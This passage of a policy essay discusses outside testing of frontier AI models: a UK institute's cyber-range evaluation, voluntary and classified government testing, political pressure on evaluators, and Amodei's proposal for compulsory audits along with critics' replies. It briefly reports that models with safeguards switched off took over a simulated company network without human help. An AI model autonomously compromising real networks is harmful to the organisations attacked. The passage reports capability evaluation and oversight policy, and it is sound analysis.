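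The UK's AI Security Institute showed the value of this kind of access on 1 December 2026, when it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, so the result does not show that they could take over a well-defended company's network. The institute still concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the top level of cyber risk on the company's scale.

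Ordinary customers could not have run this test, because they can't switch the safeguards off. The test also gave the public a second opinion on OpenAI's rating of its own models. But the institute and the company agreed. If OpenAI had rated the models low risk and the institute had found them high risk, the institute could have published its finding or pressed ministers to act, but it had no power to stop the release.

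The institute's access is also voluntary, because no British law requires a company to give it a model. In September, the institute was reportedly about to lose access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A government can put more pressure on a company than a university can, but government testers still have to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they test.

According to an anonymous blog post, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Trump's executive order of June 2026 told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. Companies can't train their models on questions they have never seen, so secret tests should stay useful for longer. But independent researchers can't check the quality of those tests, and the public may never learn the results. The agency also has a conflict of interest, because it may want to use the models for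 its own hacking.

Government testing also depends on who is in power, because a president can end a testing programme that he or a predecessor created by order. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, and that July his administration set out a hands-off policy. By May 2026 the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests before release (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). According to the anonymous post, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for the new order on 21 May after Sacks intervened.

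Officials might also go easy on a company the president likes and be harsh with one he doesn't. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", so an unfavourable government report on Anthropic could look political even if it was fair. The AI Act offers some protection against this by making the Commission give reasons for its requests. Private evaluators have a different weakness, since they depend on the company for access and sometimes for money. It makes sense for both government and private evaluators to test the most dangerous models, because the same pressure is unlikely to sway both.

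### Amodei's proposal and its critics

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would make outside testing compulsory. The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the pace of development. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

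Amodei still believes in voluntary action. He has long argued that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", because recruits and customers reward good practices and competitors then copy them. He also accepts that competition can push companies towards worse practices. He thinks AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that those choices matter more now that progress is so fast. He presents Anthropic's commitments as first steps towards rules that would bind everyone.

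Anthropic had published more detailed ideas in June. Companies would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from looking for the most lenient one, a practice called "evaluator shopping". These ideas come closer to the successful reform in Gujarat than anything in the accord or in Illinois's law, and they would rule out arrangements like Anthropic's own contract with Accenture.

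Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. He based this partly on a proposed threshold of 10^25 computing operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he worried the rules would burden smaller developers and give the richest ones an advantage. A $1 million audit would cost 5% of revenue for a company with $20 million in revenue, but only 0.005% for one with $20 billion.

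This is a good objection to a low threshold, but not to compulsory audits in general. Illinois exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, so the same audit would cost a covered company less than 0.2% of its revenue. However, a revenue exemption can miss dangerous models, since a small company can build one.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission. They don't need it, and OpenAI delayed Astra without it. But one company's delay does not slow its competitors, and Amodei wants a law mainly because it would bind competitors too. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks called fears about AI harming people "a panic". If he is right, there is much less reason to compel companies by law.

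Some people who favour regulation distrust the companies' proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

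Anthropic could gain from a law requiring embedded evaluators. It already hosts METR, so the law would add less to its costs than to those of a competitor starting from nothing. That is a reason for other people to write the details, especially the thresholds and the rules for choosing evaluators. But a law that suits Anthropic can also benefit the public.

Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. New York dropped its audit requirement under industry pressure, and the NYU Stern Center says technology companies lobbied fiercely against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Trump still opposes federal legislation and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse, so the audits due in Illinois from 2028 may be the first that an American developer cannot refuse.
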